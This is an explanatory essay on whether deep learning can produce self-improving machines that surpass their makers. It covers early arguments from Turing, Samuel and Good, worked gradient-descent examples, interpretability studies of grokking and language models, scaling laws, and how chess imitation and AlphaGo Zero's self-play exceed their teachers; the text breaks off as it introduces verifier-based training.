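# Deep learning as a route to machines that program themselves and surpass their makers

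## What it means for a machine to program itself

Deep learning is a way of making computer programs by training large neural networks on data instead of writing out instructions line by line. Today's chatbots, coding assistants and many game-playing programs are made this way. Some of these systems now write software, including software that their developers use to build the next systems. This has revived interest in an idea from the 1950s and 1960s that a machine good enough at designing machines could improve on itself, the improved version could do the same, and eventually the result would be far more capable than the people who started it. Researchers call this process, in which each improved system is better at making the next improvement, recursive self-improvement.

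Whether deep learning leads to machines that program themselves and surpass their makers depends partly on what counts as a machine programming itself. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, surveyed 1,250 papers and found that the field's vocabulary ("self-refine", "self-play", "self-evolve") doesn't distinguish between very different ambitions. The same word may describe both a model that corrects an error in its draft and an agent that rewrites its own code.

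### The parts of a trained system

A neural network is a program made of many simple units. Each unit takes in numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes on an output. The weights determine what the network does, so similar units with different weights might translate French or play chess. Nobody chooses the weights by hand. They usually start out random, and a training procedure changes them. The standard procedure is gradient descent, which compares the network's output with the desired one and changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training repeats this over very many examples.

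A language model is a network that developers first train to predict the next piece of text. The result is called a base model. Further training usually follows, much of it reinforcement learning, in which the system acts, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score may come from a person or from a verifier, which is anything that checks an answer automatically, such as the rules of a game or a unit test (a small program that checks whether another program works correctly).

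On its own, a language model only turns text into more text. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can carry out tasks with many steps, such as finding a fault in a program, changing the code and running it again. The scaffold is the ordinary code around the model that gives the agent its prompts, tools and memory. In *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat the model and the scaffold as the two places where an agent can change. Changes to the scaffold are quicker to make and easier to undo than changes to the model's weights.

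### Five senses of self-programming

Self-programming means that a system changes what determines its own behaviour. In the weakest sense every trained network does this, because training, not a person, sets its weights. People supply nearly everything else: the arrangement of the units, the data, the measure of error, the training procedure and the computers. Ren and colleagues call a system with a fixed learning algorithm a learning system, however well it learns. For them, true self-improvement requires the system to rewrite its own operating logic, heuristics or learning algorithms. They do not apply this requirement very strictly, since their classification includes plain weight updates that the system itself brings about.

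A system can also make its own training data by playing games against itself, or by writing problems and trying to solve them. The weights still change by the same procedure, but some of the data no longer comes from people. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a model that wrote training text based on a small collection of sources and learned more from that text than it could have learned from the sources directly. People still provide the starting material and usually the test that separates good output from bad.

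An agent can edit its scaffold, which consists of its prompts, memory, tools and the code that controls its loop, without changing the model's weights. Chen and colleagues consider this the most concrete form of an agent rewriting itself, because anyone can read and edit a scaffold, including the agent. Others supply the underlying model and usually the benchmark used to decide whether to keep an edit.

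In a more ambitious kind of self-programming, a language model helps discover algorithms used in training. The model proposes candidate programs, an evaluator scores them, and the search continues from the better ones. Chen and colleagues cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system whose discoveries feed back into the infrastructure of AI development. People pose the problem and write the evaluator. The term "self" applies only loosely, because the benefit goes mostly to whichever system developers train next.

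In the fullest sense, a machine programs itself when it builds its successor, with agents designing the next model, training it and judging the result. No published system does all of this unaided. According to Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?*, people still set the goals, design the experiments and decide which changes count as progress. The article quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who described the stage reached by October 2025 as "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy". Anthropic says that by May 2026 its Claude models were writing over 80% of its merged code, while people still chose which problems to work on.

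All five depend on something that defines "better". Chen and colleagues write that "every improvement loop is a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment." They separate bounded self-refinement, which improves a system against a fixed outside evaluator, from open-ended recursive self-improvement, which also changes the criteria. Nearly all the papers in their survey describe the bounded kind, usually with an automatic signal and a person who audits the outcome. The survey may understate how far self-improvement has progressed, since AI companies publish only part of their work.

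In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" includes. Few systems improve themselves without a good deal of outside machinery if the self is only a model's weights, but if it is a whole AI company, including staff and computers, then self-improvement is what research organisations already do. The interesting cases lie in between, and anyone making a claim about one of them needs to specify who or what supplied the signal.

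### Turing, Samuel and Good

The standard objection to all this dates from 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, could do only what "we know how to order it to perform". Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replied that the evidence available to Lovelace did not rule out a machine that could do more. He answered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us, by saying that machines often surprised him, though he did not expect this to silence his critics. He thought that people who find such surprise impossible are assuming that anyone who knows the premises sees all their consequences at once.

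Turing's better reply came from the idea of a learning machine. He reckoned that writing the program for an adult mind by hand, at his own rate of about a thousand digits a day, might take sixty people fifty years. He proposed instead to program something like a child's mind and educate it. The experimenter would build one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another, using judgment in place of natural selection. A reward would make the behaviour that led to it more likely, and a punishment would make the behaviour less likely. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a success. He also noticed that a pupil taught only by reward and punishment cannot receive more information than the number of rewards and punishments, so a teacher needs a second channel, such as a language. Developers of language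 models now combine the two in a similar way, training first on a great deal of text and afterwards with rewards.

Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant" of what goes on inside it. This answers Lovelace, because people who cannot follow a machine's internal workings have hardly ordered its behaviour step by step. Turing also asked how learning can change the machine's rules if those rules already describe how it will react to any history whatever. He answered that the rules which change are lesser ones, of temporary validity, and compared the arrangement to the Constitution of the United States. In a neural network, the training procedure corresponds to the constitution and the weights to the laws that change under it. The argument shows that a machine can do things nobody knew how to order, but not that it can revise the procedure by which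 it learns, although Turing did write elsewhere in the paper that a machine could come to modify its own programs.

Within the decade, Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that a computer could learn to play better checkers than the person who programmed it, in 8 or 10 hours of machine-playing time. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached by a weighted sum of features, such as mobility. After each move, it compared its earlier score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead. If the two differed, it treated the earlier score as wrong and adjusted the weights. It practiced by playing against itself as two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its scoring after every move, while Beta kept the same scoring for a whole game and adopted Alpha's if Alpha won. When Alpha had collected enough black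 marks for losing, usually three, the program set Alpha's most important weight to zero to get it unstuck. After 28 games, the program was approaching the level of "a better-than-average player", though its learning was erratic.

Samuel gave the program the rules, a list of 38 features to choose from, and one fixed term that learning could not change, the advantage in pieces. He noted that if the sign of that term were reversed, the program would learn to play a better and better game of give-away checkers. He wanted the program to invent its own features but found no satisfactory way to make it do so. Beating its author is a real achievement for a program, but how much of one depends on how well the author plays. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel's follow-up paper, describes a much stronger program that was "still unable to outplay checker masters".

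Samuel also considered neural networks but set them aside. He thought that a randomly connected net, trained by reward and punishment, should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that the nets anyone could build at the time were far too small. His own method worked immediately, although it needed reprogramming for every new task.

The explosion argument first appeared in connection with such nets. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report on an early kind of neural network, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then clearly occur. The version people usually quote is from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued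 that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

Good believed that the first ultraintelligent machine was "most likely to incorporate vast artificial neural circuitry", mainly because he expected it to need something like the brain's enormous parallelism. It would learn from positive and negative reinforcement, and its instruction would resemble a child's. He allowed that even this first machine might not contain a neural network, and he declined to guess the principles behind later ones, which ultraintelligent machines would design. His argument for an intelligence explosion does not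 rely on neural networks. Good also thought it more likely than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, but none was.

I. J. Good called the intelligence explosion unquestionable, which seems too strong. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine guarantees that it would be a better designer than any person, but does not determine how much effort each further improvement takes. If every step takes far more effort than the last, machines would keep improving without anything like an explosion.

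### Superhuman at a task, general, or both

A system is superhuman at a task when it does better than the best people at that task, however well or badly it does at others. General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of tasks, including new ones, with little task-specific preparation. Definitions differ, but an ordinary adult has general intelligence without being superhuman at anything. Good's machine would be superhuman at intellectual tasks in general.

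Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) treat performance and generality as separate scales in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (AGI is artificial general intelligence). According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of the performance scale, a "competent" system matches at least the median skilled adult and a "superhuman" one outperforms all humans. The 2023 table, reproduced on the blog Zbigatron, lists the chess program Stockfish as superhuman but narrow, and has no example of a system that is both superhuman and general.

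*Continually self-improving AI* sets a different standard, under which a system need only be better than its creators at improving itself. Good's argument starts from a machine that surpasses people at everything, but a machine that surpassed them only at AI research might be enough to start the process he describes.

### The argument as a chain

The argument that deep learning leads to machines that far surpass their makers consists of five claims. Evidence for one often doesn't support the next.

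1. Training yields real competence. The alternative is a store of memorised answers. Good knew the problem from chess, where a program might beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap, which he called "a hollow victory". His remedy was to shuffle the starting positions of the pieces, so that memorised openings would be useless.

2. Competence can exceed its sources. Samuel's program is a clear case, but checkers has rules that settle who won, and many fields have nothing of the kind. *Continually self-improving AI* attributes its own results to quantity making up for quality, and asks whether a created system can truly surpass its creator or only out-grind them. Where a cheap check can pick the best of a million attempts, out-grinding may be all that anyone needs.

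3. The competence extends to AI research. Much of the engineering has checkable results. Choosing which questions deserve an experiment does not, and Chen and colleagues identify this as the bottleneck that keeps people in the loop.

4. The gains compound. Turing compared minds to atomic piles: in most of them an idea produces on average less than one further idea and the disturbance dies away, but above a critical size it keeps growing. He asked whether a machine could be "supercritical". Evidence on this is thin, because a better product is not the same as a better improver, that is, a better procedure for proposing changes. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (2026) examined 114 studies of self-improvement, 90 of which described their own systems as recursively self-improving. Only 22% audited two or more reruns of the improvement loop, so in most cases it is hard to tell a dependable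 process from a lucky run.

5. The result is general. Reinforcement learning with automatic checks has raised performance in coding and mathematics, where checks are easy to come by, and Salvaggio argues that it does not follow that models are advancing in the other ways that self-improvement would need.

A person can reject the fourth claim and still expect generally superhuman systems, arriving at whatever pace human researchers and larger computers allow. Gains could also compound within programming and AI research alone, producing a system that is superhuman in those fields and mediocre at much else.

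## How training writes a program into a network

A trained network's weights determine whether it has real competence or only a store of memorised answers. Gradient descent is simple enough to work through by hand, but it is much harder to determine what it has encoded in a large network's weights. Researchers have reconstructed this completely only for very small networks.

### One step of gradient descent

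The smallest network has a single weight, w, which multiplies an input, x, to give an output. Suppose w is 0.5, x is 2 and the correct output, or target, is 3.

The forward pass runs the network on its input, which gives 0.5 × 2 = 1. The loss measures how wrong this output is. With squared error, it is (1 − 3)² = 4. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. Here it is 2 × (output − target) × x = 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. The minus sign means a larger weight would give a smaller loss. The update moves the weight against the gradient, scaled by a step size. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 0.5 − 0.1 × (−8) = 1.3. The output is now 2.6, and the loss has fallen from 4 to 0.16.

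Another step takes w to 1.46 and the loss to 0.0064, and further steps bring w closer to 1.5, the value that gives exactly 3. With a step size of 0.25, the first update would instead take w to 2.5, where the output is 5 and the loss is 4 again, and the next would take it back to 0.5. A step size larger than 0.25 would make the loss grow.

### Many layers, and text

Useful networks have many layers, each of which takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. Between layers, the network applies a simple function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Without this function, the whole stack could do no more than a single layer. A weight in an early layer affects the loss only through the layers after it, so its gradient is less obvious.

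Backpropagation finds all the gradients in one backward sweep by multiplying rates of change along the path from the loss to each weight. Suppose a network computes h = w₁ × x and then output = w₂ × h, with w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 1 and the same input (2) and target (3) as before. The output is again 1 and the loss is 4. The loss changes with the output at a rate of 2 × (1 − 3) = −4. Multiplying this rate by h gives the gradient for w₂, which is −4. Multiplying it by w₂ gives the rate at which the loss changes with h, also −4, and multiplying that by x gives the gradient for w₁, which is −8. The sweep reuses each layer's results to compute the gradients for the layer before it, so it takes only a small multiple of the computation in a forward pass, even with billions of weights.

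If both weights now take a step of size 0.1, w₁ becomes 1.3, w₂ becomes 1.4, and the output is 3.64, which overshoots the target. Each gradient measures the effect of changing one weight while the others stay fixed, but each step changes them all together. This is one reason training takes many small steps. In practice, each step uses a random batch of examples rather than all of them, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

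For a language model, the examples come from text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes a stretch of text and assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the actual next token, so a probability of 10% gives a loss of about 2.3 and a probability of 50% gives about 0.7. Nobody has to label the examples, because the text itself supplies the correct next token. Nearly all language models are transformers, networks in which attention layers pass information between positions in the text and other layers process each position separately.

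A network can get better at predicting the token after "36 + 59 =" by learning to add or by memorizing that sum after seeing it many times. The training loss doesn't distinguish between the two, so researchers have to test the network on new sums or examine its internals to find out which it learned.

### An algorithm that nobody wrote

The most complete look inside a trained network so far is of a very small transformer. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and kept the rest for testing. The network soon got every training pair right but nearly every test pair wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, accuracy on the test pairs rose to nearly 100%.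 Researchers call this late generalisation grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the finished network does. It treats numbers as rotations, like the positions of a hand on a clock with 113 hours. For an angle θ, which is some multiple of 360°/113, it represents the first number a by the sine and cosine of θa, and the second number b by the sine and cosine of θb. Its middle layers then combine these according to the school identities

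cos θ(a + b) = cos θa cos θb − sin θa sin θb

sin θ(a + b) = sin θa cos θb + cos θa sin θb

Adding the angles adds the numbers, and multiples of 113 drop out because a full turn leads back to the start. For every candidate answer c, the network then computes cos θ(a + b − c), which reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the correct remainder. With one angle, the nearest wrong answers would score about 0.998, barely below the correct one. The network uses five different angles and adds the resulting cosines, which all peak at the correct answer and largely cancel elsewhere.

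Several findings support this explanation. Nanda and colleagues found that activity throughout the network rises and falls periodically as the inputs change. The matrix that turns the last hidden layer into answers consists almost entirely of sines and cosines at the five frequencies, with a residual under 0.55%. Of the 512 hidden units, 433 closely follow a simple formula in the sines and cosines of a single frequency.

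The tests that altered the network seem more convincing than any of these correlations. Replacing the 433 units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70%. With only the hidden activity that the proposed algorithm doesn't use, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

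They could also watch the algorithm form by measuring, at each stage, how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs and did not use the frequencies. From then until pass 9,400, it gradually built the rotation mechanism, though its test results barely changed. Test accuracy jumped only afterwards, when the network lost its memorised answers. Nanda and colleagues attribute this to weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step and therefore favours solutions with small weights.

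Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, built a network simple enough to solve by hand, and the weights that performed the task were also trigonometric. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a second algorithm that transformers find for the same task, which its discoverers named "Pizza" to go with "Clock", the rotation method. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) notes that one network can contain several algorithms side by side.

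Nobody programmed the network to use rotations, and Nanda and colleagues had to discover afterwards that it did. People did choose the task, the network and the weight decay, and the trigonometric identities had been known for centuries. The result is still a very clear answer to Lovelace's objection, though the task has almost no practical interest.

### Inside language models

Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work to analyse one small network that performs a single task, whereas a commercial language model has billions of weights and performs many. Anthropic's researchers write in *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* that they don't understand how models do most of what they do, but they have traced some individual computations.

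Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Their method replaces dense parts of the network with sparser stand-ins whose units are easier to interpret, then traces which units influence which. When the model adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the size of the answer, along the lines of "around 40 plus around 50 is around 92". Another path computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. This procedure differs from both the method taught in school and the rotation method.

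The same researchers found that the model plans ahead when it writes rhymes. Emmanuel Ameisen, one of the team, explains in TWIML AI's *Exploring the “Biology” of LLMs with Circuit Tracing with Emmanuel Ameisen* that the model picked the rhyming word "rabbit" before composing the line that ends with it. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" inside the model, it wrote a different line ending in "habit". This is better evidence of planning than the rhyme alone, since a model could happen to find a rhyme when it reached the last word. It is also evidence that a model trained to predict one token at a time can prepare for later ones. The stand-ins only approximate the original network, though, and a few traced examples don't establish how often the model works this way.

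Arithmetic in language models often looks less elegant than in Nanda's network. Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models do sums with a large collection of partial rules, each of which covers only certain inputs or results. One unit they list raises the scores of answers such as "5", "05" and "005", and they classify it as responding to results between 4 and 6. No single rule can add, but enough of them together can usually produce the right number, because each raises the scores of answers with some property. The models therefore neither look up every sum nor run one general method.

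In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for information that a model can use in many ways, specifically the concepts it is ready to put into words, whether or not it has done so yet. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, estimates how a pattern of internal activity would affect the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. Like backpropagation, it uses rates of change, but it measures how the output depends on internal activity instead of how the loss depends on the weights. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) summarizes the method.

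According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), these patterns make up a small part of the model's activity but have a large effect on some tasks. Once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Since the same pattern helps answer several questions, it seems unlikely that the model stores a separate response for each one. When such patterns were blocked, the model still produced fluent text and recalled simple facts, but lost much of its ability to reason.

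The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which a small part of the brain's activity becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, comment on the comparison in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) and place the reportable patterns in a band of the model's intermediate layers. Their commentary came out of several rounds of exchanges with an Anthropic researcher while the report was still changing, so it isn't an independent replication. We can describe what the model learned without settling whether it is conscious.

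### What more weights and more data buy

Developers have improved language models largely by making them bigger and training them on more text. The usual formula for the effect on the loss is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the average loss on text that the model hasn't seen. N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because many sentences could continue in more than one way. A and B set the size of the penalties for having too few weights and too little data. The exponents α and β determine how quickly these penalties shrink as N and D grow. Researchers estimate all five constants by training many models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results.

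In the best-known fit, from 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put α at about 0.34, β at about 0.28 and A at about 406. With these values, the penalty for limited size is about 0.35 for a model with a billion weights, 0.16 with ten billion and 0.07 with a hundred billion. The first tenfold increase removes 0.19 from the loss and the second only 0.09. Each tenfold increase leaves a little under half of the penalty, so each step adds ten times as many weights as the last but removes less than half as much loss. The penalty for limited data shrinks even more slowly with each tenfold increase in data, and increasing weights and data tenfold together takes roughly a hundred times the computation.

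The general shape has held up better than these constants, which are now mainly of historical interest. The constants describe one family of models and one mixture of text, and researchers at Epoch AI got noticeably different values when they reanalysed the data in 2024.

The effect of lower loss on a model's abilities is less clear. Average loss is a poor guide to any particular skill, since a model could learn to add without much changing its average loss over all text. Nanda and colleagues cite earlier work in which large models improved abruptly on many benchmarks while their loss fell smoothly. Diminishing returns in loss therefore don't have to mean equally diminishing returns in ability, but the formula doesn't rule that out.

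Research in 2025 and 2026 has looked more closely at how scale affects what a model learns, beyond how well it predicts. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) cite an argument by John Morris and colleagues that language models memorise their training data until the dataset is large enough relative to the model, at which point something like grokking begins. If this is right, adding weights without adding data could give a model more room to memorise. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that a single model might represent well-covered topics cleanly and sparsely covered ones badly. This is only a hypothesis, but it is important for AI research because there is, by definition, little text about new research.

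### Shortcuts and memorised cases

Gradient descent favours whatever lowers the loss, including methods that work only on the training data. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) collects examples. Networks trained on small datasets often take shortcuts, relying on a feature that happens to correlate with the right answer. Some language models did worse on a popular set of school maths problems when researchers changed only the numbers, which suggests that the models had partly memorised the originals.

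Researchers trained a transformer only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it developed an internal record of the board's state, although nobody had shown it a board. Many people took this as evidence that learning to predict can produce a model of the world. A later analysis found that the network updated this record using many local rules, such as one that applied only when a player had just moved to A4 and there were pieces on B4 and C4. The network did represent the board, but it didn't use the short general rule that a person would learn.

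GPT-3, a model from 2020, could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the total wrong for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. Kumar and colleagues point out that the newer model may have learned one general procedure for adding things, or enough separate procedures to cover the cases that people try. We can't tell which from its answers on familiar cases.

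### The fractured-representation argument

Kumar and colleagues generalize this worry into the hypothesis that conventional training tends to produce a "fractured entangled representation". *Fractured* means that the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and *entangled* means that things that should be independent affect one another. They compare it to software in which programmers have copied the same logic into many files. The ideal is a "unified factored representation", with one mechanism for each regularity and separate controls for separate features.

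Their main experiment uses networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network takes the coordinates of a point and gives the colour there, so running it on every point produces the whole image. The original networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user chose one or more of 15 images as parents, and the program mutated the networks behind them to make the next generation. There was no target image, and one lineage led to a picture of a skull.

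Kumar and colleagues converted the bred skull network into standard layers, gave a copy random weights, and trained the copy with SGD to reproduce the same picture. The two skulls look the same. The researchers then drew the activity of every hidden unit as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and particular units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves don't match until the final layer. Changing a single weight in the bred network can open the mouth or close an eye, while in the trained network it only distorts the picture.

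The experiment shows that identical outputs can come from very different internals, but it is less clear how much this tells us about language models. The trained network had one picture to reproduce and nothing to generalise to, so nothing in its training favoured finding the symmetry. A language model is trained on text in which the same regularity appears in countless contexts. Kumar and colleagues raise this point and accept that enough examples might cause a network to unify its mechanisms. They also checked whether the disorder came from how they viewed the units, and found that it remained when they viewed them in other ways. They do not attribute the disorder to gradient descent alone. In earlier work, an evolutionary algorithm that aimed directly at a Picbreeder image also produced bloated networks, so having a fixed target may matter more than the method used to reach it.

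A rerun of Picbreeder fits this explanation. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) recreated the site's conditions with AI agents choosing the pictures instead of people. Sakana AI's summary, *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, reports that the agents' skull was less fractured than one trained with gradient descent, but less cleanly organised than the one people had bred. The agents also tended to return to the same kinds of images.

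Other replies accept the skull result but dispute that ordinary training can't do better. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of a Picbreeder network, reset its adjustable weights and retrained it by gradient descent. Some of the symmetric internal features came back. They also cut a dense trained network from 5,477 weights to 343 by repeatedly removing units that duplicated others and retraining the rest, which left clearer structure inside. To measure the structure, they changed each weight slightly and used an image-reading AI model to check whether the picture still showed a skull. Three standard pruning methods scored zero on this test, while theirs scored above zero on all three pictures they tried. The results depended heavily on the number of layers, with scores peaking at a different depth for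 each picture and poor on either side of the peak. Gradient descent found reusable parts in these experiments, but only under narrow conditions.

Sheppard and colleagues trained a second, smaller network to compress and reconstruct the main network's internal activity, and changed the training objective to penalise the main network when its activity was hard to compress. On a picture of a butterfly, this made the main network's internals visibly more regular. They also tested whether this regularity had practical value, using modular division, a task related to Nanda's. With weight decay alone, the median network took 98,000 steps to generalise, while the best version with the added penalty took 8,000. Networks with neither took a median of 1.255 million steps, but all of them generalised, which suggests that weight decay speeds up grokking on such tasks but isn't always necessary. The method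 isn't dependable yet, since one variant without weight decay generalised in only one of eight runs, and nobody has shown that the method works on a large language model.

A fractured network may also have trouble learning new things. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) tested this by studying catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of networks to lose old abilities when they train on new data. They hand-built networks that computed the absolute value of x using its symmetry, so that changing one weight changed the slope on both sides of zero. They then trained these and ordinary networks alternately on two slopes, using only positive values of x, and tested them on negative values. The symmetric networks forgot much less, but only when the new task suited their structure, because too large a change of slope could break even a well-organised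 network. This result matters more for self-improvement than the skull does, because a machine that repeatedly retrains itself would need to keep its old abilities. However, it comes from toy networks, and Stanley and Lehman also helped propose the original hypothesis and co-wrote Sheppard's paper, so independent tests would be valuable.

The evidence on how fractured current language models are is mixed. Sheppard and colleagues note that researchers have found smooth, regular internal structures for counting, colours and the days of the week. They also cite a 2026 finding that GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well after changes to the prompt that didn't affect its meaning. Researchers have no accepted way to measure how fractured a large model is.

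### Is it "mere pattern recognition"?

If the phrase means matching a new input to stored examples, it doesn't describe the modular-addition network. The network answers thousands of sums it never trained on, and Nanda and colleagues could replace most of its hidden units with formulas without making it less accurate. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) calls the network's method a "clever algorithm", which seems fair.

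Language models are harder to describe in a phrase. Their partial rules for arithmetic are patterns, but a model that combines two incomplete calculations into an exact sum, or chooses a rhyme before writing the line, is also computing with intermediate results, which the word "recognition" leaves out. Calling this "mere" pattern recognition implies a limit on what such methods can achieve, and the evidence does not establish one. The evidence does support a more specific worry, that a procedure made of many narrow rules may work wherever the training data were plentiful and fail without warning elsewhere. Researchers can sometimes determine which sort of procedure a model uses for one task, but they cannot yet determine what proportion of its abilities depends on each.

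## How a system can become better than its teachers

A small change in how developers use a trained network can make it better than the people it learned from, and training it on results instead of examples can improve it further. Close imitation alone would leave it little better than those people, because a base model learns to predict what they wrote, including their mistakes.

### Averaging out mistakes

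Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained transformers to play chess using only games by weak players, drawn from about a billion games on the chess site Lichess. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. Each model had 50 million weights and received the moves as plain text, without the rules, the state of the board or the players' ratings. To rate the models, the researchers had each one play 300 games against Stockfish at three levels of difficulty. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

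The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The one trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass its teachers. The successes also depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how closely a model's choices follow the probabilities it has learned. At temperature 1, a model that gives a move a 40% probability plays it 40% of the time. Lower temperatures favour the most likely moves, and near zero the model almost always plays the most likely one. The two successful models beat their teachers' ratings at a temperature of 0.001.

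Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in some position, and 15% make each of four different mistakes. At temperature 1, a model that imitates them perfectly finds the best move 40% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling them, which raises the figure to 64%, and a temperature near zero raises it to almost 100%. Lowering the temperature works like taking a vote among the players. But if 45% of them made the same mistake, a temperature near zero would make the model repeat it almost every time.

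Zhang and colleagues proved that when all teachers contribute equally, an exact imitator gets the average of their results, which can't exceed the best teacher's. Sampling at a low temperature, which makes the imitator favor its most likely choice, can beat the best teacher if the teachers' most popular choices do better overall than any individual teacher. This can happen with a single teacher who makes random mistakes, or with several who are good at different things.

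The chess results fit this account. At the lowest temperature, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 chose Stockfish's preferred move 29.6% of the time, against 22.6% at temperature 1. Its chance of winning rose by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five in some positions, which makes sense in a game that one blunder can decide. To explain why the strongest model failed, Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of players' moves in common positions and found less among stronger players. A player rated 1000 may play like one rated 1500 who makes random errors, but the same may not hold between ratings of 1500 and 2000. Three datasets are thin evidence for this, and the measure left out most of the middle game, where positions rarely recur.

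This kind of averaging explains how a model can beat every one of its teachers, but because the good moves were already in the games, it gives no reason to expect a move that none of the teachers would have considered. Zhang and colleagues make the same point, describing their work as removing errors and not as evidence of new abstract reasoning.

### Self-play

In self-play, the new information comes from the rules of a game. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, had learned partly from expert human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, began with random play and knew nothing about Go except the rules, as its developers explain in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*. Its neural network took a board position and gave a probability for each possible move, along with an estimate of who would win. The program improved this network by repeating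 three steps:

1. Search. From the current position, the program explored possible continuations, guided by the network, and spent most of its effort on the moves that looked best. This gave it a new set of preferences among the moves, usually better than the network's first guess.
2. Play. It chose a move according to these preferences, then did the same for the other side, until the game ended and the rules determined the winner.
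3. Training. Gradient descent changed the weights so that the network's first guesses moved closer to the preferences found by search, and its estimates of the winner moved closer to the actual results.

Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 60% and move B 30%. Search finds that A loses a large group of stones a few moves later, so it rates B much higher. Training then shifts the network towards B in this and similar positions. The next search spends less time on A and can look further ahead, so it finds better moves for the network to learn from. Samuel's checkers program also learned from its own look-ahead. A search can go wrong if the network evaluates future positions incorrectly, but training on the results of finished games gradually corrects those errors.

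AlphaGo Zero surpassed human players within a couple of days, after about five million games against itself. A person playing ten games a day would need almost 1,400 years to match that. Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017) reports that after three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. DeepMind then extended the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

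These programs are nearly a decade old, but they remain the clearest cases of machines that surpassed human ability without learning from human examples. They had two advantages that are rare outside games. Using the rules, a program could work out exactly what would follow from any move, and it could easily determine who had won.

### Learning from a verifier

Language models usually can't simulate the consequences of their answers, but in some fields a verifier can check the answers. In maths, for instance, it can compare a model's final answer with the known solution. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

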